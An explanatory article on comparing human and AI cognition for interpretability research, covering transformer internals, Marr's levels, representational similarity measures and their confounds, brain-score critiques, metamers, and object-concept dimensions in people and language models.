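# Comparing Human and AI Cognition as a Source of Hypotheses for Interpretability

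## What it means for people and neural networks to share a component

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the systems of adjustable numerical weights behind modern AI. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a network's behaviour by its internal features and computations. Researchers in this branch need hypotheses about what to look for, and psychology is one source of them. Psychologists find a memory effect, a reasoning error or a pattern of response times, and interpretability researchers look for a part of the network that does the same job as whatever produces it in people.

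When asked for the capital of Illinois, people may think first of Chicago, which is far bigger than Springfield, the correct answer. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) logged people's keystrokes as they typed answers to questions like this one. They also asked whether something comparable happens in language models, with Chicago ranked above Springfield at some stage of the computation before the order reverses, and if so, where. The model's answer can't settle this, because a model that outputs "Springfield" may have ranked it above Chicago throughout.

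If such a stage exists and works in the model much as it does in people, the two have a *shared component*, meaning a representation or processing step that does the same job in a similar way in people and in a network. A representation is a pattern of activity in a brain or a network that carries information about something. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "a similar way".

### What is inside a language model

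A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. One run of the input through the whole network is called a forward pass. The model writes a sentence by repeating forward passes, adding one token to the text after each.

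Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the list but adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write a layer like this:

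$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. Attention consists of several heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content the head adds to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately and often retrieves facts.

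Because the outputs of the model's parts are added together, a researcher can split the final result into contributions from each part. A researcher can also apply the model's last step to the residual stream at an early layer, which gives a rough set of next-token probabilities for that point in the computation. Hu and colleagues used this method to look for Chicago.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly work with *features*, which are directions or other geometric structures in a network's activation space that correspond to a concept. They also look for *circuits*, which are sets of parts and the connections between them that together carry out some computation.

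A researcher can read information out of a network or change something in it. The standard tool for reading is the probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to detect, say, whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change something in the network. Ablation switches off part of the network, patching replaces the activations at one place with activations from a run on different text, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

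Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also used state capitals in an intervention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and their analysis suggested that the model got from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. A probe could have found Texas in the activations, but only the swap shows that the answer depends on it. But Barez and colleagues warn that a successful intervention may identify only one of several pathways. For instance, a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

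### Marr's levels and three kinds of sameness

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires explaining it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as an example. The *computational* level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits our rules for a bill: the order of the goods makes no difference, buying nothing costs nothing, and a refund cancels a purchase. The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine does it, through a representation of numbers (Arabic numerals, say) and a procedure (start with the rightmost digits and carry). The *implementation* level covers the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with different hardware.

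One level up, a single function likewise allows many algorithms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of picking the option with the highest expected value. A system could calculate every expected value and compare them, choose the option with the highest value in the most likely outcome, or sample a few outcomes and average each option's value across them.

*Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and matches research methods to each level. At the computational level, researchers have the unusual advantage of knowing exactly what developers trained the model to do. A system that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When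 counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When decoding a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time if it was an improbable string of words.

For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow from cognitive psychology, which infers hidden processes from errors, response times and judgements of similarity. People spot a single green letter among red ones at once, but they slow down when only a combination of colour and shape distinguishes the target. Models that take both images and text show a matching pattern, losing accuracy as distractors are added only when they must search for a combination. They also mix up the features of neighbouring objects, as people do in tests of visual memory.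 Ku and colleagues infer that people and models both build objects out of reusable features and suffer interference when they process many objects at once. The evidence for this claim about algorithms is behavioural. Ablation and patching belong to the implementation level. Ku and colleagues compare them with optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen neurons, and Anthropic likewise names neuroscience as an inspiration for its work on Claude.

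With the levels in hand, "the model does it the way people do" breaks up into separate claims:

- Same behaviour: the two systems give the same answers, make the same errors and find the same items hard.
- Same representation: the two systems encode the items in a similar way.
- Same algorithm: the two systems carry out similar steps on those representations.

Marr placed representation and algorithm on the same level of analysis, but he noted that several algorithms can usually work with the same representation. Evidence that people and neural networks share a representation is therefore not enough to show that they share an algorithm. The comparison does not concern their hardware.

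People and language models can show the same behavioural effect to very different degrees. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in another colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests for language models, includes a text version. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% when the word and colour matched to 92.5% when they clashed, while the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models' Stroop effect was about seven times as large as people's, though the gap was smaller for bigger models.

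In arithmetic, a person and a language model can give the same answer using different algorithms. Suppose a child and a language model both answer 75 to 48 + 27. The child adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how several language models do sums and found no such procedure. Instead, they found a collection of neurons that each follow a rule of thumb, such as activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The combined effect of these rules, in no particular order, explains most of the models' accuracy, and the paper calls them a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that models use a common set of these neurons whether the problem is written in symbols, computer code or words.

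The contrast is with the schoolbook method, though, which people don't always use. Someone who estimates that 48 + 27 must be a bit under 80 is also using a rule of thumb. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers follows the child's steps in its text, whatever happens within each forward pass.

Even two neural networks that behave alike can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could produce different algorithms, even with the same training data. Some networks learned a familiar algorithm that the researchers call the Clock, others learned a previously unknown one called the Pizza, and some ran several in parallel.

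### From a human finding to a test

Many of the findings about people that researchers apply to neural networks come from dual-process theory, the view that human thinking combines fast, automatic processes with slow, effortful ones. Recognising a famous face is fast, while multiplying two-digit numbers in one's head is slow. Psychologists dispute how sharp the division is, but the theory clearly suggests that when someone is asked for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" comes to mind quickly and automatically, and a slower process corrects it.

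To get from there to a claim about a network takes five steps. For Illinois they would run as follows.

1. Start from a human finding. People have more trouble when a familiar wrong answer competes with the right one.
2. Predict an internal component. If a model resolves the conflict in a similar way, there should be layers at which Chicago outranks Springfield, and some later heads or MLPs that reverse the order.
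3. Search for it. Read out the ranking at every layer, both for places like Illinois and for places like France, where the capital is also the best-known city.
4. Intervene. Ablate the parts that seem to reverse the order. The model should now answer "Chicago" for Illinois and still answer "Paris" for France. If it gets France wrong too, those parts do something more general than settle a conflict.
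5. Make a new prediction that could fail. The same ablation might, for example, make the model call a whale a fish.

The last two steps matter most because a large model has so many heads and layers that a researcher who searches all of them for something resembling a human process has a fair chance of finding it by luck.

Some comparisons test a prediction about a network's behaviour without examining its internals. Ku and colleagues describe research that began with tasks people do worse on when they think aloud, such as recognising faces or learning a category that has exceptions. The researchers predicted that models would also do worse on such tasks if they wrote out their reasoning first, and the models did. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is some evidence that people and models behave alike on these tasks, but it doesn't show which component, if any, is responsible.

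### Reasons to expect shared components, and reasons not to

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, makes a strong case for expecting people and neural networks to share components. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Sripada favours the view that language models are our "cognitive cousins", which have arrived at representations, procedures and a division between automatic and effortful processing similar to ours. The alternative view is that they are fancy autocompletes that have picked up enough tricks to sound like people. Sripada admits to emphasising the case for similarity because audiences tend to know the opposing case, and does not regard the matter as settled.

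Sripada's main reason is that prediction is a powerful training signal. Each word of a text provides a measure of how far off the model's guess was and which way to correct it, and no other signal is as rich. Cognitive scientists had begun making prediction central to their theories well before language models arrived. In a 1980 experiment, people read sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks", and their brain activity changed within a few hundred milliseconds of the odd word. If brains also learn by predicting, they share a training signal with language models. Sripada used to think that evolution had hard-wired the split between fast and slow thinking, but changed position after finding a similar split in a small model trained only to predict text.

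Another reason is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and so the more alike any two successful systems will be. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins call this idea contravariance. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove versions of it for pairs of artificial networks. Suppose that the activations of two networks match at two neighbouring layers, but only up to an affine map, which may stretch, mix and shift the coordinates, so that individual units need not correspond. Suppose also that the task requires the earlier layer to use at least $m$ of its $d$ units in a genuinely nonlinear way. Then at least a fraction $m/d$ of that layer's units must match one to one with units in the other network. If a task requires a layer to use 80 of its 100 units this way, at least 80 of the 100 have a counterpart. A further theorem shows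 that, for minimal solutions to hard tasks, a match at the final layer spreads back through the earlier ones.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable. That goes well beyond the theorems, which concern two networks with similar layered designs, particular kinds of nonlinearity, and no more units than they need. It's not obvious that a brain or a large language model meets these conditions. Still, contravariance, the principle that easier tasks have more solutions, can explain why networks learn both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms for modular addition, which is an easy task.

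Sripada adds that the design of transformers narrows the options further. Production systems, an old and successful family of models in cognitive science, describe the mind as a store of current information plus a huge set of if-then rules that update it. In a transformer, heads and MLPs add content to the residual stream when they find a match. This similarity exists because engineers built in the residual stream, not because the model learned it. In *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Sutton reports a related point from Sripada's colleague Richard Lewis, that some of the important ideas behind neural networks came from cognitive science.

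People wrote most of the training text, and it is full of their associations, categories and mistakes, so a model that predicts it well has to capture a good deal of how people think. This is probably the simplest reason to expect human-like behaviour, but it is also the weakest reason to expect human-like algorithms. For example, Ku and colleagues report that language models judge the similarity of colours much as people do, even though the models have never seen a colour and so can't be using vision.

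The first reason to doubt that people and neural networks share a component is that their hardware differs. Marr observed that some algorithms suit some hardware better than others. A brain can easily support many connections, which favours doing many things in parallel, while attention gives a transformer direct access to everything in its context. When *CogBattery* gave models a list of 16 words to learn, they recalled 13.5 on the first trial, against 7.2 for people. The models did not improve with repetition, while people gained about one and a half words per trial. The list was still in the models' context, so the test hardly strained their memory, although it strains people's.

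Language models also receive different input from people. They were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and Carroll had taken this as good evidence that they don't think as people do. Sripada replies that the models receive tokens and rarely deal with single letters, so the error reflects something like their senses rather than their thinking. That seems right for this error, but it also means that any human process that depends on letters, sounds or sights may have no counterpart in a model that learned from text alone.

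Sripada estimates that a child needs perhaps 100 million tokens of language to become fluent, while a model needs 100 to 300 billion. Sripada calls this gap an embarrassment for the cousins view, but responds that the two may still reach the same state by different routes. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, list architecture and the kind and amount of training data among the main obstacles to treating language models as theories of the mind.

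The linguist Resnik raises the objection at the algorithmic level in a commentary that Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. He imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything humans ever wrote, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Resnik also doubts that contravariance carries over from vision to language, because language consists of quite distinct subproblems, each of which could have its own solution. Futrell and Mahowald answer that people seem to handle sound, grammar and meaning together much more than this division allows. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could probe, even if its mechanism turned out to differ.

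How much a shared component would prove depends on how the network acquired it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a feature of human cognition emerges in systems shaped by different pressures, it probably reflects a general principle of intelligence. Training on human text weakens this inference because it makes the pressures less different. A model may have a feature because any intelligent system would need it, or because it learned to imitate people who have it. This distinction matters a great deal for cognitive science but less for interpretability, since a component that came from imitation is still in the network for researchers to find and ablate.

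## How similarity between representations is measured

Researchers can't tell whether a person and a language model represent sentences in a similar way by comparing their patterns of activity number by number. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token, while one set of brain scans often compared with it covers about 12,000 voxels (small blocks of brain tissue). Nobody knows in advance which number corresponds to which voxel, and there may be no such pairing.

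Researchers have several ways to measure *representational alignment*, the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar or different. These measures differ in what they count as similar, and each can give a high score to two systems that work quite differently.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares the relations between items. It takes three steps:

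1. Choose some items, such as pictures or words, and record each system's response to every item.
2. Within each system, compute how dissimilar the responses to each pair of items are. The most common measure, according to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. If a person's responses to a dog and a cat correlate at 0.8 across voxels, their dissimilarity is 0.2.
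3. Correlate the two tables of dissimilarities.

Here is an example with four items, which make six pairs. All the numbers are invented.

| Pair | Person's brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| car, bus | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| cat, car | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| dog, car | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| dog, bus | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| cat, bus | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Researchers often correlate the ranks of the pairs rather than their raw values. The two rankings here differ only by two swaps of adjacent ranks, and their rank correlation is 0.89. Real studies use more items. Kriegeskorte's comparison of people and monkeys used 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs.

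*Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that the table of dissimilarities leaves out what each individual neuron does. RSA can therefore compare a brain scan with a layer of a network, or a person with a monkey, but a high RSA score can't show that any particular unit in one has a counterpart in the other.

### Encoding models and noise ceilings

A linear encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activations. The person and the network receive the same sentences, and for each voxel the researcher looks for a weighted sum of the network's activations that matches the voxel's response. The standard method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ like this:

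$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the voxel's response to sentence $i$ and $x_i$ is the list of activations for that sentence. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights, with strength $\lambda$. Without the penalty, 1,600 weights could fit the responses to a few hundred sentences perfectly, including the noise.

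The researcher then tests the weights on held-out sentences, which played no part in the fitting. One common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{network}}}{E_{\text{average}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{network}}$ is the total squared error of the network's predictions on the held-out sentences, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the total squared error from always guessing the voxel's average training response. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means they are worse.

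No model can score 1 in practice, because brain recordings are noisy and differ even when a person hears or reads the same sentence again. Researchers therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score they could expect from any model, often by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. If the ceiling were 0.10 and a network scored 0.08, they would report that it explains 80% of the explainable variance.

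An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activations, but not the reverse. The network can represent a great deal that has no counterpart in the brain without lowering its score, as long as some combination of its activations predicts the voxel responses.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities. Let $X$ be a matrix of activations with one row per item and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The table $K = XX^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of patterns, which is large when two patterns point the same way. Let $L$ be the same table for the other system. In its linear form, CKA is

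$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the pairs with large entries in one table also have large entries in the other.

CKA can be high for uninteresting reasons. With few items and many units, each item's similarity to itself dominates both tables. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that the usual version changed little even when shuffling broke the link between neural responses and stimuli, and recommended a debiased version. CKA can also be high because similar inputs produce similar activations in almost any network, even one with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts for the similarity of the inputs. In its example, the adjusted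 score was 0.43 for two random networks and 0.72 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

The three measures differ in which changes to a network's activations would leave the score the same:

| Measure | Changes that make no difference | Changes that can make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks | Reordering the units; rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the activations | Stretching some directions more than others |
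| Linear encoding model | In principle, any reversible linear mixing of the units, including uneven stretching | Losing information, or making it harder to read out with a weighted sum |
| Linear CKA | Reordering the units; rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the activations | Stretching some directions more than others |

If RSA uses correlation distance, it also ignores the overall strength of each response, but a rotation can change the score slightly. The table's entry for encoding models is only approximate because of the ridge penalty. Encoding models are still the most permissive of the three methods, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorem starts from the kind of match they measure.

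### The odd-one-out task

RSA can also use behaviour in place of brain activity. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one that fits least well. A participant who picks the bus from a dog, a cat and a bus has judged the dog and the cat to be the most similar pair. Language models can do the same task in words, so their choices are easy to compare with people's.

To get from choices to dimensions, researchers give each item a short list of weights that are zero or above, and measure the similarity of two items by the dot product of their lists. The model of the choice is

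$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, and the dog has weights (1.5, 0.5), the cat (1.5, 0.2) and the bus (0, 1.8). The dot products are 2.35 for dog and cat, 0.90 for dog and bus, and 0.36 for cat and bus. The model predicts that people will pick the bus as the odd one out 73% of the time, the cat 17% and the dog 10%.

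The weights start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each item has weight on only a few dimensions. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the items with the highest weights on it. If dogs, cats and horses have the highest weights on the first dimension, they might call it "animal", and they might call the second "large".

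The penalty and the ban on negative weights make the dimensions nameable. Rotating the whole space leaves dot products unchanged, so without these constraints infinitely many sets of dimensions would fit the choices equally well. Naming the dimensions still takes judgement, because "large" and "vehicle" would be hard to tell apart if most of the large items were vehicles.

Researchers can also fit a network's own representations to people's choices, but the network that best predicts those choices may not be the one whose representations are most similar to people's. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) ran a model-recovery test, which used a known model to generate choices, and found that this model wasn't always the best predictor of them.

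### Different features with the same similarities

In the invented example, a device that measures only an object's size would match the person's brain more closely than the network does. If the device scores the cat 1, the dog 2, the car 6 and the bus 9, and the differences between scores are used as dissimilarities, its rank correlation with the brain is 0.94, compared with the network's 0.89. The device doesn't detect whether an object is an animal, but its correlation is high because the animals in the example happen to be small and the vehicles large.

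Two networks can get a high RSA score while relying on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect and produced it in image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position gave away the category. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. Its accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the first network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score for the two networks was about as high as for two normally trained ones. It was much lower when the researchers placed the pixels differently.

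The result was the same with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network that had learned from ordinary images.

Dujmović and colleagues ran a further experiment to address the objection that they had rigged the pixel positions and that real confounds wouldn't line up so neatly. This time they used no brain data and placed the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near each other, faces near other faces, and so on. The resulting network matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained one did. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, so a network could rely on any one of these and still produce roughly the right table. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove a confound explains any published result,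 but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

They most strongly recommend that researchers describe a high score as similarity of geometry, without implying similarity of mechanism. They also recommend using several differently sampled datasets, other measures alongside RSA, and controlled experiments that vary the candidate features independently. For instance, testing with an elephant and a toy car would reveal the device that registers only size. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetries in the stimuli as another possible confound to check for.

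### Brain scores and simple properties of text

The best-known evidence that language models resemble the brain comes from encoding models. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and in one dataset it explained 100% of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity, which would support Sripada's view that brains and language models share a training signal. Untrained models also predicted brain activity surprisingly well.

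Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings and found two problems. One was that Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the sentences when choosing held-out data, so a passage could have some sentences in the training data and others in the test data. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a model can score well just by treating neighbouring moments as similar. To show this, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used only information about which moments were close together in the same passage, and no language. With shuffled data, it did at least as well as GPT-2 XL.

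When the researchers held out whole passages, the baseline scored zero, as its design guaranteed. GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The link with next-word prediction disappeared, except for a gap between models that use context and simple word vectors, which don't. The choice of split also affected which layers seemed to match best. In the largest dataset, these were the early and late layers when the data was shuffled, and the middle layers when whole passages were held out. An interpretability researcher who relied on the shuffled result to choose layers would have studied the wrong ones.

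The other problem was that simple features accounted for most of the remaining score. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from each sentence's position in the passage and its number of words, and used similar features for the other two datasets. For the largest dataset, they added word vectors that ignore context. These baselines accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. In the largest one, adding GPT-2 XL to the baseline significantly improved predictions for only 3.4% of voxels.

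For the untrained version of GPT-2 XL, position and word count accounted for over 98%. In an earlier preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain how an untrained network can contain this information. Its MLPs give every token's activations a slightly positive average, so the sum of the activations across a sentence grows with the number of tokens.

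Researchers can address these problems by holding out whole passages, trying several ways of combining activations across tokens, and including the simple properties in the regression to measure only what the network adds beyond them. Most of the field already holds out whole passages. Of the 28 studies on other datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one had shuffled its data.

The criticism rests on three small datasets, with five to ten participants each, and large models may overfit more on so little data. In *Open reviews*, a commentary on a preprint of the paper, Nastase (2025) notes that studies with more participants or longer recordings did find the link with next-word prediction. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the wider evidence leans toward such a link. A baseline that tracks position may also capture some real language processing, because in one of the datasets brain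 activity rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning.

Newer work has made the controls stricter. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) proposes adding baselines for nuisance factors and ceilings based on how well one brain predicts another. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) applied matched controls to 432 prediction results, and 67 survived. Averaged over participants, the gain over the nuisance baseline was indistinguishable from zero in all three datasets. However, in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that correlations between models and brains survive when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or use new similarity measures, though these checks address different concerns from position and word count. Language models probably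 predict something real about how brains process language, but much less than the early scores suggested.

### Inputs that only the network recognises

The measures described so far compare responses to items that researchers chose. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used the network to generate the items. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as the same. To make one, the researchers recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural image or a speech recording, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise the metamer.

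People recognised metamers from early network stages, which still looked or sounded much like the originals. For late stages, people's accuracy fell to near chance and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks classified these metamers as easily as the originals. This held for all ten standard image networks and both standard speech networks. Three of the image networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity. Across the wider set of networks in the study, benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were.

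Other networks couldn't recognise most of these late-stage metamers either, and the ones they recognised more often were also easier for people to recognise. The mismatch therefore seems to come largely from quirks of the individual network, and less from a general difference between brains and machines.

Feather and colleagues propose using metamers as a test alongside brain prediction. They also found that training a network on images with small alterations designed to fool it made its metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Passing the test proves little by itself, since a system that merely copied its input would pass. Researchers also can't yet compute metamers for a human brain, because they would need access to its internal responses. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers. Language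 models are harder to test this way because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in tiny steps.

### Simple features and complex ones

Even without confounds or quirks, a similarity score can miss half of what a system does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input perfectly. One question depended on a simple linear feature and the other on a complex nonlinear one. In the layer just before the answers, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the complex one for about 5%.

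RSA gave misleading results on such networks. A network that computed both features looked almost the same as one that computed only the simple feature, and very different from one that computed only the complex feature. Even networks that had learned the same complex task didn't look very similar to each other.

Networks tend to learn simple features first, which explains part of the gap. When the researchers trained a network on the complex feature first, the gap narrowed. The rest arises because a complex feature can be computed in different ways. For example, a network that has to detect whether exactly one of A and B is present could use one unit for "A without B" and another for "B without A", or it could use units for "A or B" and "both A and B". The first pair of units can't distinguish "both" from "neither", and the second can't distinguish A alone from B alone, so no transformation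 turns one representation into the other.

Lampinen and colleagues' networks represented the harder feature in more ways, which seems to conflict with contravariance, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. But Yamins and Nayebi's theorems apply to networks with no more units than they need, and these networks had many more. Brains and large language models may well be closer to Lampinen and colleagues' networks in this respect.

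Noise ceilings also become harder to interpret. If two people compute something complex in incompatible ways, neither person's brain activity will predict that part of the other's, and the researcher will treat it as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling while missing an important part of the computation. Lampinen and colleagues consider it a real possibility that brains have the same bias towards simple features, but they don't claim that it's true.

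Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better metric would be enough to fix this bias. A metric that ignored variance would give noise equal weight. Interventions such as ablation help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased tools. Lampinen and colleagues instead recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and checking whether the representations found so far account for all of it. In the small network, ablating the simple feature would leave the answers to the complex question intact, which would show that the account was incomplete. Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so this check can only be partial for such models.

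### Newer measures

Several recent proposals aim to make similarity scores better at distinguishing between systems. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that existing measures often conflict and tests them on cases where the correct grouping is known. A good measure should group networks with the same architecture and training and separate those that differ in either. Combining complementary measures also grouped recordings from the same brain area across subjects and separated recordings from different areas.

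*Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a model layer that resembles one visual area is also about as similar to each neighbouring area as that visual area is. These patterns of similarity between areas are very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them. Models that score equally on ordinary measures also get different results on this test.

Other studies examine which parts of the activity a similarity score reflects. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares the decisions decoded from each system trial by trial, which excludes activity unrelated to the task. *Back to the Feature* examines which dimensions of a language model's activations contribute to its match with the brain. Identifying these dimensions is more useful for interpretability than a single score because researchers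 can ablate them.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* raises the objection that bears most directly on shared components. It found that a small and unrepresentative group of units can produce a match, and that standard metrics can't distinguish networks that share circuits from networks that merely produce indistinguishable outputs. It proposes also comparing encoding manifolds, which are maps that place units close together if they respond similarly. This comparison could show that two systems with the same table of dissimilarities between dogs, cats, cars and buses divide the work among their units in very different ways.

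## Concepts of objects, numbers and time in people and models

Psychologists have collected 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, who were shown three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. The judgments cover 1,854 everyday objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same triplets to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. GPT-3.5, which takes only text, received each object's name and a short definition. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text), received photographs, as people had. Both models are now old, but the study is still one of the most detailed comparisons of its kind.

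### Sixty-six dimensions of everyday objects

Du and colleagues used each model's choices to derive 66 dimensions that predict which object the model will pick. They kept 66 because earlier work had found 66 in people and because extra dimensions beyond about 60 hardly improved the predictions, so the number is not itself a finding.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predict (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
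| Best possible score, given how consistent the choices are | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions place in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that a single label describes clearly | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | |

The last row is the main evidence that people and models share dimensions. The threshold is fairly lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Still, the matches make sense, as people and both models have dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport.

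The differences are also systematic. People have dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things, but GPT-3.5 has none for colour or shape. It makes finer distinctions between kinds of things, such as frozen treats and hot drinks, or livestock and wild animals. Some of this comes from the set-up, because definitions rarely mention an object's colour. Du and colleagues found that giving the text model descriptions of the individual photographs brought its choices closer to people's. But Gemini had the photographs and still lacked dimensions for red and black. It also merged the human dimensions "animal" and "disgusting" into one for insects.

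The researchers then compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. GPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did in a representational similarity analysis, and Gemini's matched about 85% as well. With an encoding model, which can reweight the dimensions, GPT-3.5's reached 90% and Gemini's nearly equalled the human dimensions. The match was closest in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

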